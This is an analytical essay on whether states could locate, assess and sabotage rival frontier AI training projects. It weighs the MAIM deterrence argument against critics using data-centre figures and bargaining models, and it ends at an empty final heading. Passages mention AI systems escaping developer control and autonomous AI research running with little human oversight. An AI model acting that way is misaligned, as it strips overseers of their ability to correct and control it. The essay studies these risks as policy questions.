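# Can states verify and disable foreign AI training projects? Intelligence limits, sabotage and the risk of escalation

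## What a state would have to find, understand and stop

A frontier AI project is an effort to build a model at or near the limit of current AI capabilities. A few companies, mostly in the United States, run most of these projects, and Chinese firms are some way behind. Some strategists expect this work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) and then to superintelligence, which would far exceed people. They argue that if a rival were getting close, a state could find the project, judge the danger and stop it. In one version of the argument, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the prospect of sabotage would deter states from racing to superintelligence.

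The question is practical in late 2026 because developers report that AI does a growing share of AI research. In September the American developer Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in earlier years. It estimated that AI's use in research could account for about 80% of the speed-up (Marketplace, *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, 2026). Data centres have also become targets in war. Iran attacked Amazon sites in the Gulf in March (Help Net Security, *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*), and drones set fire to a site of the Russian company Yandex in October (Cyprus Mail,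 *Drones hit Yandex site in first major attack on Russian data hub*, 2026).

### The parts of a project

Most of the money goes on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Developers use graphics processors (GPUs) or similar AI chips, such as Google's TPUs, and pack them close together so they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and public records, describes one standard Nvidia cabinet in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The cabinet is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary data centre draws around 10 kilowatts.

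Fans and air conditioning can't remove that much heat. Instead, liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat. The site also needs a grid connection or its own gas turbines, often both, and backup generators, which usually burn diesel. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres, and Epoch AI expected it to take about two years and a few thousand construction workers to build.

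The buildings, power supply and cooling stay where they are. Chips arrive by lorry and could leave the same way, but they need somewhere suitable to go, and Help Net Security notes that older data centres designed for lower power densities can't run this equipment without being rebuilt.

The training data, code and model weights are all files. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model without repeating the training. A trillion weights, at one byte each, take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Keeping a copy therefore costs next to nothing, and burning down a data centre destroys the weights only if the owner has no copy elsewhere.

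Researchers can move too, and much of what they know spreads without them. Denain and Wu (2026) list some of the routes in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*: publications and rumours, working backwards from a model's behaviour, learning that something is possible, and training on text that a leading model generated. As an example of the last, they cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese firm MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

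A project can also use several sites and share them with other users. Epoch AI's table of large data centres lists Anthropic as a user of six: three owned by Amazon, two by SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and one by Fluidstack. One of the SpaceXAI sites and the Fluidstack site also have other users. An attacker would have to hit several companies' property to stop Anthropic's work, and hitting either of the shared sites would also stop other users' work.

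### How large a site is

Two measures describe the size of a site. IT power, in megawatts (MW), is the electricity the computing hardware can draw, excluding cooling and other overheads. Processing power is given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines one H100e as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the chip's theoretical peak with 8-bit numbers.

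The figures below for the three American sites come from Epoch AI's current data, and those for the Chinese site come from its page on *Huawei Horinger*. The last column is calculated by division.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
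| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |

For scale, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle has the most power but Colossus 2 has the most compute, because the sites run different chips. Abilene and Horinger differ even more, with each megawatt at Abilene supporting about two and a half times as much compute. So an analyst who has worked out a site's power supply from its cooling equipment still needs to know which chips are inside to estimate its compute.

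These estimates are fairly loose. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle. The figures also go out of date quickly. The leading sites of mid-2024 had about 100,000 H100e, and Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since. The biggest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

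In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. An attack that wrecked the power supply and spared the chips would leave the owner with most of its investment intact.

### Training, inference and experiments

Training produces a model. Chips process enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, in a run that often lasts weeks or months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question or write code. The project depends on a very large machine until training ends. Sabotage then becomes harder, because the project's most valuable product is a file, and one copy of the model can run on a small fraction of the chips that trained it.

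How long does a run take? If it needs $C$ operations in total, on a site with $N$ H100-equivalents that achieves a fraction $u$ of its theoretical peak, then the time in seconds is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times u \times 1.979 \times 10^{15}}$$

Training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's xAI, took around 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate. The whole of Colossus 2 could do that in 2.6 days at peak speed, but real runs fall well short of the peak. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% of peak for the main phase of training at the Chinese firms they studied. At those rates, the run would take about one to two and a half weeks, or twice that if the developer used 16-bit numbers, which H100s process at half the speed of 8-bit ones. Epoch AI also estimates that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so a run one year further along the trend would take the same site roughly five to twelve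 weeks. By this rough arithmetic, a rival can watch a large site being built for a year or two, but then has perhaps a few weeks to catch any particular run.

Interrupting that run might also achieve less than it seems to. Denain and Wu calculated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at the Chinese firm Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and models that were never released. The sample is small, the OpenAI figure dates from 2024, and the shares measure money rather than computing operations. Still, if most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a developer that loses a run but keeps its notes has lost the less expensive part. An attacker could also take encouragement from these figures, since disrupting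 experiments for months might hurt a project more than spoiling one run.

Experiments, training and deployment can all go on in the same buildings. Epoch AI's definition of an AI data centre covers all three, and a site can divide its chips among several users at once.

### Three tasks and a condition

A government that believed a rival was close to a dangerous system would have to locate the project, judge what it was doing and how near it was to a dangerous result, disable it for long enough to matter, and withstand the response. All four steps would have to succeed. If the government had an 80% chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones, its overall chance would be 41%.

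Locating a project starts with national technical means, a term from Cold War arms control for a state's own surveillance tools, such as satellites and signals interception, which it uses without the target's consent. These tools are one way to do verification, which means checking whether another state is doing what it says or has agreed to do. Inspections with the target's cooperation are another. Epoch AI thinks the common comparison with the Manhattan Project is somewhat inapt, because a gigawatt site surrounded by rows of chillers is much harder to keep secret. That reasoning is sound for very large sites but weaker for those under 100 MW, which Epoch AI finds harder to spot and which can add up to a lot of compute. A state that wanted to hide chips or data centres from rivals and inspectors would presumably build small sites.

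Judging a project looks harder, since even outsiders who were invited in have struggled to do it. For its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with Anthropic's researchers, which no foreign intelligence service could count on. METR still reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both significantly uncertain. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the conclusions. An intelligence service might settle for a cruder answer than METR wanted, such as whether a rival has started its largest run yet, but the size of a run is only a proxy for danger.

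It is also unclear what counts as "near". One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that the company issued a day apart in November. In one, Anthropic judged that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In the other, a filing for its stock-market listing, the company determined that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both can be true. A foreign government would face the same choice between judging the existing model and forecasting the next one, with far less information.

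Once a state has found and understood a project, it could try to disable it through covert sabotage or a kinetic attack. Covert sabotage is damage done in a way that hides who did it, or that there was an attack at all. A kinetic attack is physical destruction by missiles, bombs, drones or explosives. Lawyers and strategists also distinguish preemptive attacks, which respond to a threat the attacker believes is imminent, from preventive attacks, which are meant to stop a threat that may arise later. Bombing a half-built data centre because of what its owner might train there in two years would be preventive. Bombing a site in the belief that its owner was about to use a finished model in a cyberattack would be preemptive. Most scenarios in which one state stops another's training project are preventive.

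Whether a delay is long enough to matter depends on what the attacker wants the time for. A few months might be enough to finish a negotiation but useless to a state that is three years behind. It also depends on how quickly the defender can reconstitute the programme, meaning rebuild it from surviving equipment, people and knowledge. The spread of compute across the industry helps the defender, because a developer that lost a site could try to rent another. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and SpaceX already rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Replacing a million H100-equivalents at short notice would be harder, though.

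Whether the attacker can bear the response depends partly on attribution, which is working out who carried out an attack. A target that can't identify its attacker may hesitate to retaliate, or it may blame the wrong state. The danger is escalation, a gradual or sudden increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Retaliation could begin with the attacker's own data centres. The United States is the country most exposed to this because it has more large AI sites than any other, and their locations are fixed.

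## The argument that threatened sabotage would deter a race

In March 2023, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which proposed stopping dangerous AI projects by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it under anything like current conditions. He called for an international moratorium with no exemptions, even for militaries. Governments would shut down all large training runs and the GPU clusters behind them, track every GPU sold, and cap the compute that anyone could use to train a model. They would lower the cap over the years because better algorithms get more out of the same compute.

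Yudkowsky wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should run some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was needed to make large training runs less likely. This position is coherent for someone who thinks one such run could end the human race, but much harder to defend for someone who puts the chance at a few per cent.

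The attackers in Yudkowsky's scheme would obey the same ban as everyone else, and they would target a large cluster, which is a physical object that an agreement can define. The best-known later argument for attacking AI projects has neither feature.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They expected states to threaten one another's AI projects to protect themselves, without any treaty. They called this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), and claimed that it already described the position of the leading AI powers. Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restated the argument and answered its critics in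 *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. It appeared in an online magazine that Hendrycks edits and his centre funds.

The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence could use superhuman AI scientists and engineers to develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. It might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and Khoja put more weight on this speed of invention than on any particular weapon. Rivals couldn't rely on promises of peaceful use, so they would treat the project as a threat to their existence. A system that escaped its developer's control could also harm every country, so even allies would have grounds to object.

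Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", by which they mean fully autonomous AI research and development rather than the AI-assisted research that companies already do. A fleet of AI systems would design its own successors with very little human oversight, and the state that ran it could gain a large lead over the others.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected early on that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, and doubted that either could gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both described something similar, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments can't base national security on the hope that these companies are wrong.

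The remaining premise is that frontier projects are easy to spy on and disrupt. If so, any state considering a race would expect its rivals to find out and stop it, so it would hold back.

The argument combines two claims. The first, which Delaney describes as a forecast in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, is that great powers that fear for their survival will forcibly prevent rivals from racing, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The second is that the prospect of such attacks will keep the peace. A forum essay, *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, summarises the resulting policy case as being that sabotage is inevitable and stabilising, so governments should prepare to do it well. But the first claim could be true and the second false, because states might repeatedly attack each other's projects while continuing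 to race.

*Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, a term from nuclear strategy for a series of increasingly severe steps. A state would start with espionage to learn what its rival was doing. It could then move to covert sabotage, and after that to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought these would probably be unnecessary. The last step would be wider hostilities, in which the state threatened things unrelated to AI.

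Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to agree on what these steps mean before anyone takes them. They recommend holding talks about red lines (the thresholds that would provoke sabotage) and clearly linking attacks on AI projects to specific national security interests. They also want states to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival would see the protection as a drastic escalation. The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, but more stable forms add verification, such as checking where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that governments would accept such measures without strong pressure, which they expect the threat of sabotage to provide.

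### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

MAD relies on what political scientists call deterrence by punishment, since a state that launched a nuclear attack would expect a devastating attack in return. MAIM relies on deterrence by denial, because a state that raced to superintelligence would expect to lose its project. Hendrycks and Khoja complain that critics judge MAIM by the standards of deterrence by punishment, such as reliable retaliation. They see a closer parallel in American action to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons.

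That is a fair correction, but Iran had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate on anything like the American scale. China and Russia could.

Deterrence by denial still requires a state to know roughly what the rule is, and its rivals to notice a violation in time to act before the danger arrives. The rivals' threat also has to be believable, and the attack has to work if they carry it out.

### Seeing a violation

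A recursion could be harder to detect than a missile launch, because the buildings where it took place might look the same from outside the day before it started and the day after. Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, warned that states have poor visibility into rival AI programmes and that a sudden jump in capabilities could catch them off guard.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely, but reply that the problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This counters the objection that MAIM creates the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would prevent it, because a state that expects its recursion to go unnoticed has little reason to hold back, whatever makes it hard to detect.

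Their better answer is that states should build up transparency and verification. This might work, but deterrence was supposed to get states to accept inspections, and it now seems that states need something like inspections before deterrence can work well. Until then, they would have to rely on ordinary espionage, which might be enough to detect a huge new site or a company-wide change of plan. It would have more trouble telling full autonomy from very heavy AI assistance, because that distinction depends on how much human researchers still contribute. METR had trouble measuring AI's contribution to research at Anthropic even with the company's help.

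### Drawing a red line

Several critics argued that MAIM can't work because it has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it does have one, since a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help would clearly justify disruption. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, but they have never specified how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without an exact definition.

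The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If someone took down the American power grid, everyone would know it had happened, and the uncertainty would be about the American response. With a recursion, the two sides might disagree about whether it had started. A company could hand over research to AI systems a little at a time, and at each stage its government could truthfully say that people were still in charge. Courts can hear evidence from both sides before they decide what was reasonable, but no court could do this between two nuclear powers in the middle of a crisis.

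Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines are too vague, and reject "AGI" as a threshold for this reason. They suggest that governments start with a deliberately ambiguous line and clarify it in continuing talks. If talks failed, a government could use early, limited attacks to show that a rival had gone too far.

Yudkowsky's version would be much easier to verify than the MAIM line, because a ban on clusters above a certain size, backed by a register of chips, would give inspectors something to count. But the ban would also stop a great deal of AI work that most governments want, including their own. The MAIM line would leave nearly all of that work alone.

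### Having time to act

David Abecassis, a member of MIRI's governance team, argued that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave "plenty of time to disrupt". If that proved wrong, states could use better transparency to agree on an earlier red line.

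This reply is in some tension with the first half of their argument. They say rivals would be frightened enough to attack because a developer might gain an overwhelming advantage "only shortly after" it began research at machine speed. But they also say rivals could stop it because the process would probably take months or years. Both could be true. Suppose a rival needed three months to detect a recursion, decide what to do and attack. If the recursion took nine months, the leader would be in serious danger of losing its project. If it took three weeks, the rival would be too late. If it took four years, a rival only months behind could start its own recursion long before the leader finished, and might prefer that to a war. MAIM works best when the length of the recursion is between these extremes, and nobody knows whether it would be.

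An earlier red line would give states more time, but the forbidden activity would more closely resemble ordinary research. States would then have to threaten one another over work that might never become dangerous, and would presumably make more false accusations. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, made the related objection that a state with poor intelligence about its rival's progress might attack too soon. Hendrycks and Khoja treat this too as a danger of the race itself.

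### Making the threat count

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis suspect that states might lack the foresight to consider aggressive measures such as sabotage against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies need little reason to spy on a rival's AI projects, or cyber commands to prepare attacks on them, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. They add that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's strategic importance as American ones.

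This makes espionage and preparation quite believable. It is weaker evidence of whether political leaders, who would have to live with the response, would decide to attack. According to *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, most criticism of MAIM concerns political credibility. Critics argue that sabotage risks massive retaliation, that no obvious event would push leaders to act, and that the prize makes states willing to take large risks.

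Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr went further and argued that even a believable threat might not deter a state from racing. The state would lose its project whether it stopped voluntarily or raced and was sabotaged by its rivals, so the threat might give it no reason to stop.

A simple calculation helps here. Let $G$ be what a state would gain from a successful race, $L$ the extra loss it would suffer if rivals attacked rather than letting it stop voluntarily, and $p$ the chance that rivals would stop it. Racing has an expected value of $(1-p)G - pL$. If holding back is worth zero, the threat deters only when

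$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If $L$ is close to zero, as the RAND objection implies, the threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed. Suppose instead that rivals have an 80% chance of detecting the project, the same chance of attacking if they detect it, and the same chance of succeeding if they attack. They would stop the project about 51% of the time, and racing would still be worthwhile unless the extra loss were about 95% as large as the gain. A loss that large would be hard to impose if the gain is supposed to be world domination.

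Hendrycks and Khoja could dispute the values used in the same formula. They expect a series of increasingly severe attacks. Three independent attempts, each with a 51% chance of success, would stop the project about 88% of the time, and the extra loss would then need to be only about 13% of the gain. But the attempts wouldn't be independent. Spies who missed the project once might well miss it again, and a leader too frightened to attack in June might be just as frightened in September. Wider hostilities would raise $L$, but deterrence would then depend again on the threat of punishment, which a state might not carry out against a nuclear power. Their most promising response may be that fear of losing control would lower $G$, since a government that thinks superintelligence could destroy it has less to gain from developing it first.

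The formula also assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back, which is only true if its rivals hold back too. A government that suspects a hidden project elsewhere would have much more to lose by holding back, so verification matters to the threatened state as well as the one making the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage could help even if it failed to stop a rival from racing. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, they say, and might turn to less risky methods. If it ignored every warning, it would also reveal its intentions, and other states could then justify stronger action. These possible benefits would only slow a race. They are also hard to reconcile with the advice to leave projects exposed, because a threat of sabotage gives a state its best reason to protect its projects. A company that improved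 its security to keep criminals out might look to a foreign government as if it were preparing to race. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing a rival's work.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter whoever is behind it. This seems right about denial, since a developer that expects its runs to keep failing has a reason to give up even if it never learns why. But they also want to use early attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For that, the rival has to know that it was attacked, and preferably who did it and why. A developer that mistook the sabotage for a software fault would fix the fault and carry on.

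### Carrying out an effective attack

The claim that AI projects would be easy to disrupt has some outside support. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2025) describes a report that had circulated in the White House, warning that the leading American AI data centres were exposed to Chinese spying and relatively cheap sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax". They add that the hardware costs billions of dollars, the buildings are too large and hot to put underground easily, and powerful states could hold up supplies of the best chips for months or years.

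Perrigo's account is about American sites, so if the warning is accurate, it helps explain how China might deter the United States, but not whether the United States could deter China. It also describes security at only one point in time. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that better defences would take a long time and make a developer less competitive, but a government that saw superintelligence as a matter of survival could decide to fund both security and speed. Rivals have less supply-chain leverage over a project that already has its chips, because an embargo mainly delays the next data centre.

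Abecassis doubted that an attack would hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it from racing. His doubt has some support, since copies of the weights and the researchers' knowledge can survive the destruction of a building. How serious the loss is depends mostly on how long rebuilding takes. Temporary delays could be enough for Hendrycks and Khoja, who want MAIM to hold off superintelligence only for some years, until states have agreed on something more stable, but the delays would still need to add up to years.

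### Restraint, resilience and preparation

As an alternative, Mazarr has argued that the leading state should show restraint and assure rivals that it won't use its advantage to crush them. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such promises, saying that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. They have a point, but a state could make its assurances more believable by giving up options it values, which their essay doesn't discuss. Even then, no gesture would completely reassure China if it believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

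Mueller, another of the RAND critics, helped develop a different approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on getting through the arrival of AGI without a strategic disaster, however AGI comes about. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled forces. Their aim is to keep as many options as possible open for American leaders in a world with advanced AI, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

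Preparing to absorb a shock is attractive if the conditions for deterrence look doubtful, because a country can do it without having to detect a recursion, agree on a red line or attack in time. But the country must survive the shock, and Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate everyone else. If they are right, resilience might not help much. If the advantage came slowly or unevenly, there would be time to adapt, and an attack on a nuclear power would look far too dangerous for what it could achieve.

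In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), former White House official Jacob Stokes rejects the idea that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state that built it would have to find valuable tasks for it, at a reasonable cost compared with other methods, and turn the results into wealth, power and influence, which might sometimes prove unworkable. Stokes writes about AGI rather than superintelligence, so his argument doesn't refute Hendrycks and Khoja, but it weakens the case for attacking a project merely because it is close to AGI. He also raises the possibility that AGI's arrival will be "neither discrete nor observable". Arnold raises the same problem, which would affect an American attempt to stop China as much as a Chinese attempt to stop the United States.

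CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley. MAIM is easiest to picture with two governments that both want to race, but if only American companies are racing, the threat would have to come mainly from Beijing and deter Washington.

Press coverage focused on the most extreme option in the report. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* presents bombing as Stokes's suggestion and claims that he thinks AGI is inevitable. The report's summary assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists, but does not forecast that it is inevitable. None of its nine recommendations is to bomb anything. The closest is CNAS's proposal to rehearse when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project.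 Others are to create diplomatic channels on AI, to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets there first.

Stokes discusses attacks, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. In the passages that TechRadar quotes, he considers sabotage of "the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltrators or hackers, and suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes missiles and bombs as the final and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation. This order is close to that of the MAIM ladder, but Stokes presents these attacks as options to study and does not claim that they would keep the peace.

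The report gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction that security experts would start to take such attacks seriously. They also predicted that attacks on dangerous AI projects would become more accepted, but there is little sign of that in Beijing. *Military strikes on China's data centers*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". Stokes himself treats the case for an attack as unfinished, and said at an event on the report that American defence and intelligence agencies should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify one.

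## When a state would choose to attack first

An attack on a rival's AI project would harm both states, so in principle both should prefer a peaceful settlement. The same is true of wars in general, and in 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states still fight them. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, takes two answers from Fearon's article. First, each state has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent them, so the two sides may misjudge what the other would accept. Second, a state can't bind itself to keep a bargain that it will later be strong enough to break, which is known as the commitment problem. Delaney thinks both, especially the commitment problem, add to a significant risk of war in the run-up to superintelligence.

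### The commitment problem

In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 100 points. The winner of a war would take all of it, but each side would lose 10 points by fighting. Today each has an even chance of winning, so each would expect 50 − 10 = 40 points from a war. Both would do better with any division that gave each of them more than 40.

Now suppose one state is about to become much stronger, and the other's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20%. After the shift, the rising state could expect 80 − 10 = 70 points from a war and wouldn't settle for less. That would leave at most 30 for the declining state, which can expect 40 by fighting now. The rising state would promise to keep to an even split, but nothing would force it to honor that promise later, and the declining state knows this.

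Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the declining state's chances of winning now and later, and $c$ the cost of war to each side as a share of what is at stake. If the shift comes soon, the declining state does better by fighting when

$$q_1 - q_2 > 2c$$

A state would choose to attack first only if the expected fall in its chances of winning exceeded the war's combined damage to both sides, measured as a share of the stake. A slow shift in power would make war less attractive, because by fighting the state would also risk years of its present share. If the damage to each side were worth more than half the stake, no shift could be large enough to justify attacking.

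With AGI, the rising state would be the one about to build it. Its government could sincerely promise not to use AGI against anyone and still be unable to bind its successors. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes restraint, assurance and resilience. In the example, restraint and assurance would have to make the promise believable, while resilience would reduce how far the weaker state's chances fall.

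### Whether AGI would shift power that far

Thirty years after his article, Fearon wrote about AGI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He is fairly calm about it, arguing that nuclear weapons broke the link between a state's overall strength and its ability to conquer a rival, and that AGI is unlikely to restore it. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A country that used AGI to grow enormously rich still couldn't invade a nuclear power without putting its own cities at risk.

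To escape the risk of nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. The first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He thinks perfect missile defence would be harder still, and a rival could get round it by smuggling bombs into the country.

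One can always imagine an AI that overcomes each of these obstacles, for instance by controlling people's minds. Fearon replies that if there are no limits on what AGI might do, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on it everywhere, at once. He means this as a reason to set such scenarios aside, though Yudkowsky would accept something close to that policy.

Fearon thinks AGI would have little effect on $q_2$ for a nuclear power defending its own territory, and nuclear weapons make $c$ enormous. He concludes that the prospect of a rival getting AGI first doesn't justify preemptive attacks or an intensive arms race. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that AGI would face many of the battlefield obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult.

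I find one gap in this reasoning important enough to change the result for some readers.

Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security through their own agency. A nuclear arsenal doesn't protect against a system that its developer can't control, so a government that feared an accident more than conquest would still have a motive to attack. Fearon also accepts that short timelines could provoke panicked responses.

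### What leaders believe, and how a target can respond

Karl Mueller's essay in the same collection makes leaders' beliefs about AGI more important than the facts. Suppose Fearon is right that no state could disarm a nuclear rival. A government that believed otherwise might attack anyway. For AI to cause a war, Mueller argues, it must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail. He concentrates on deterrence, and sorts a target's options into three approaches:

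- **Protect and preempt** means making an attack unlikely to succeed, through defences, concealment, hardening and spare capacity. It can extend to striking the attacker's forces first, which risks the war it was supposed to prevent.
- **Threaten and respond** means making an attack too costly. Retaliating only against the attacker's AI sector may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might happily trade its weaker programme for the leader's.
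- **Reassure and reward** means making peace more attractive, for instance by sharing technology or being open about its development.

The approaches can conflict, since a state can't fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller adds that protection deters poorly if an attack takes very few resources, because even a small chance of success may then justify trying. Threats also deter such attacks less well, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden has less reason to fear retaliation.

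Mueller also points out that China might not want to attack at all. It could let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and try to put it to better use. In that case, it would want spies in their laboratories and would gain little from wrecking them. According to the summary of an earlier Mueller paper in RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty might add to the pressure for preventive action, or it might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

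### When the odds of an attack are highest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) sets out a framework for these pressures and applies it to three scenarios. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the framework's four variables in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (2025).

The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever builds it first. Clark explains that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind may think it has time to catch up.

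The decision to attack also depends on the effectiveness and cost of the available forms of attack, and a target can influence both. Burdette and Demelash suggest that if AGI requires very large amounts of compute, states could spread that compute across hardened data centres with spare capacity, so that the project wouldn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

The last variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes excessive demands that a stronger rival might make without going to war. A government that expects to fight in five years anyway may think that fighting now would do it little additional harm.

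Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The later version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still rates war as unlikely but makes this comparison for preventive attacks instead of preventive wars. The change matters because a state could sabotage a project without starting a war.

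The comparison fits poorly with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the state that is behind threatens the leader, because here the leader is the more likely attacker. This is consistent with the commitment problem, since a state with a monopoly on AGI declines relative to a rival as soon as the rival starts to catch up. The leader would also know from experience what AGI could do, and might have better means of attack.

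### A game in which both sides sabotage

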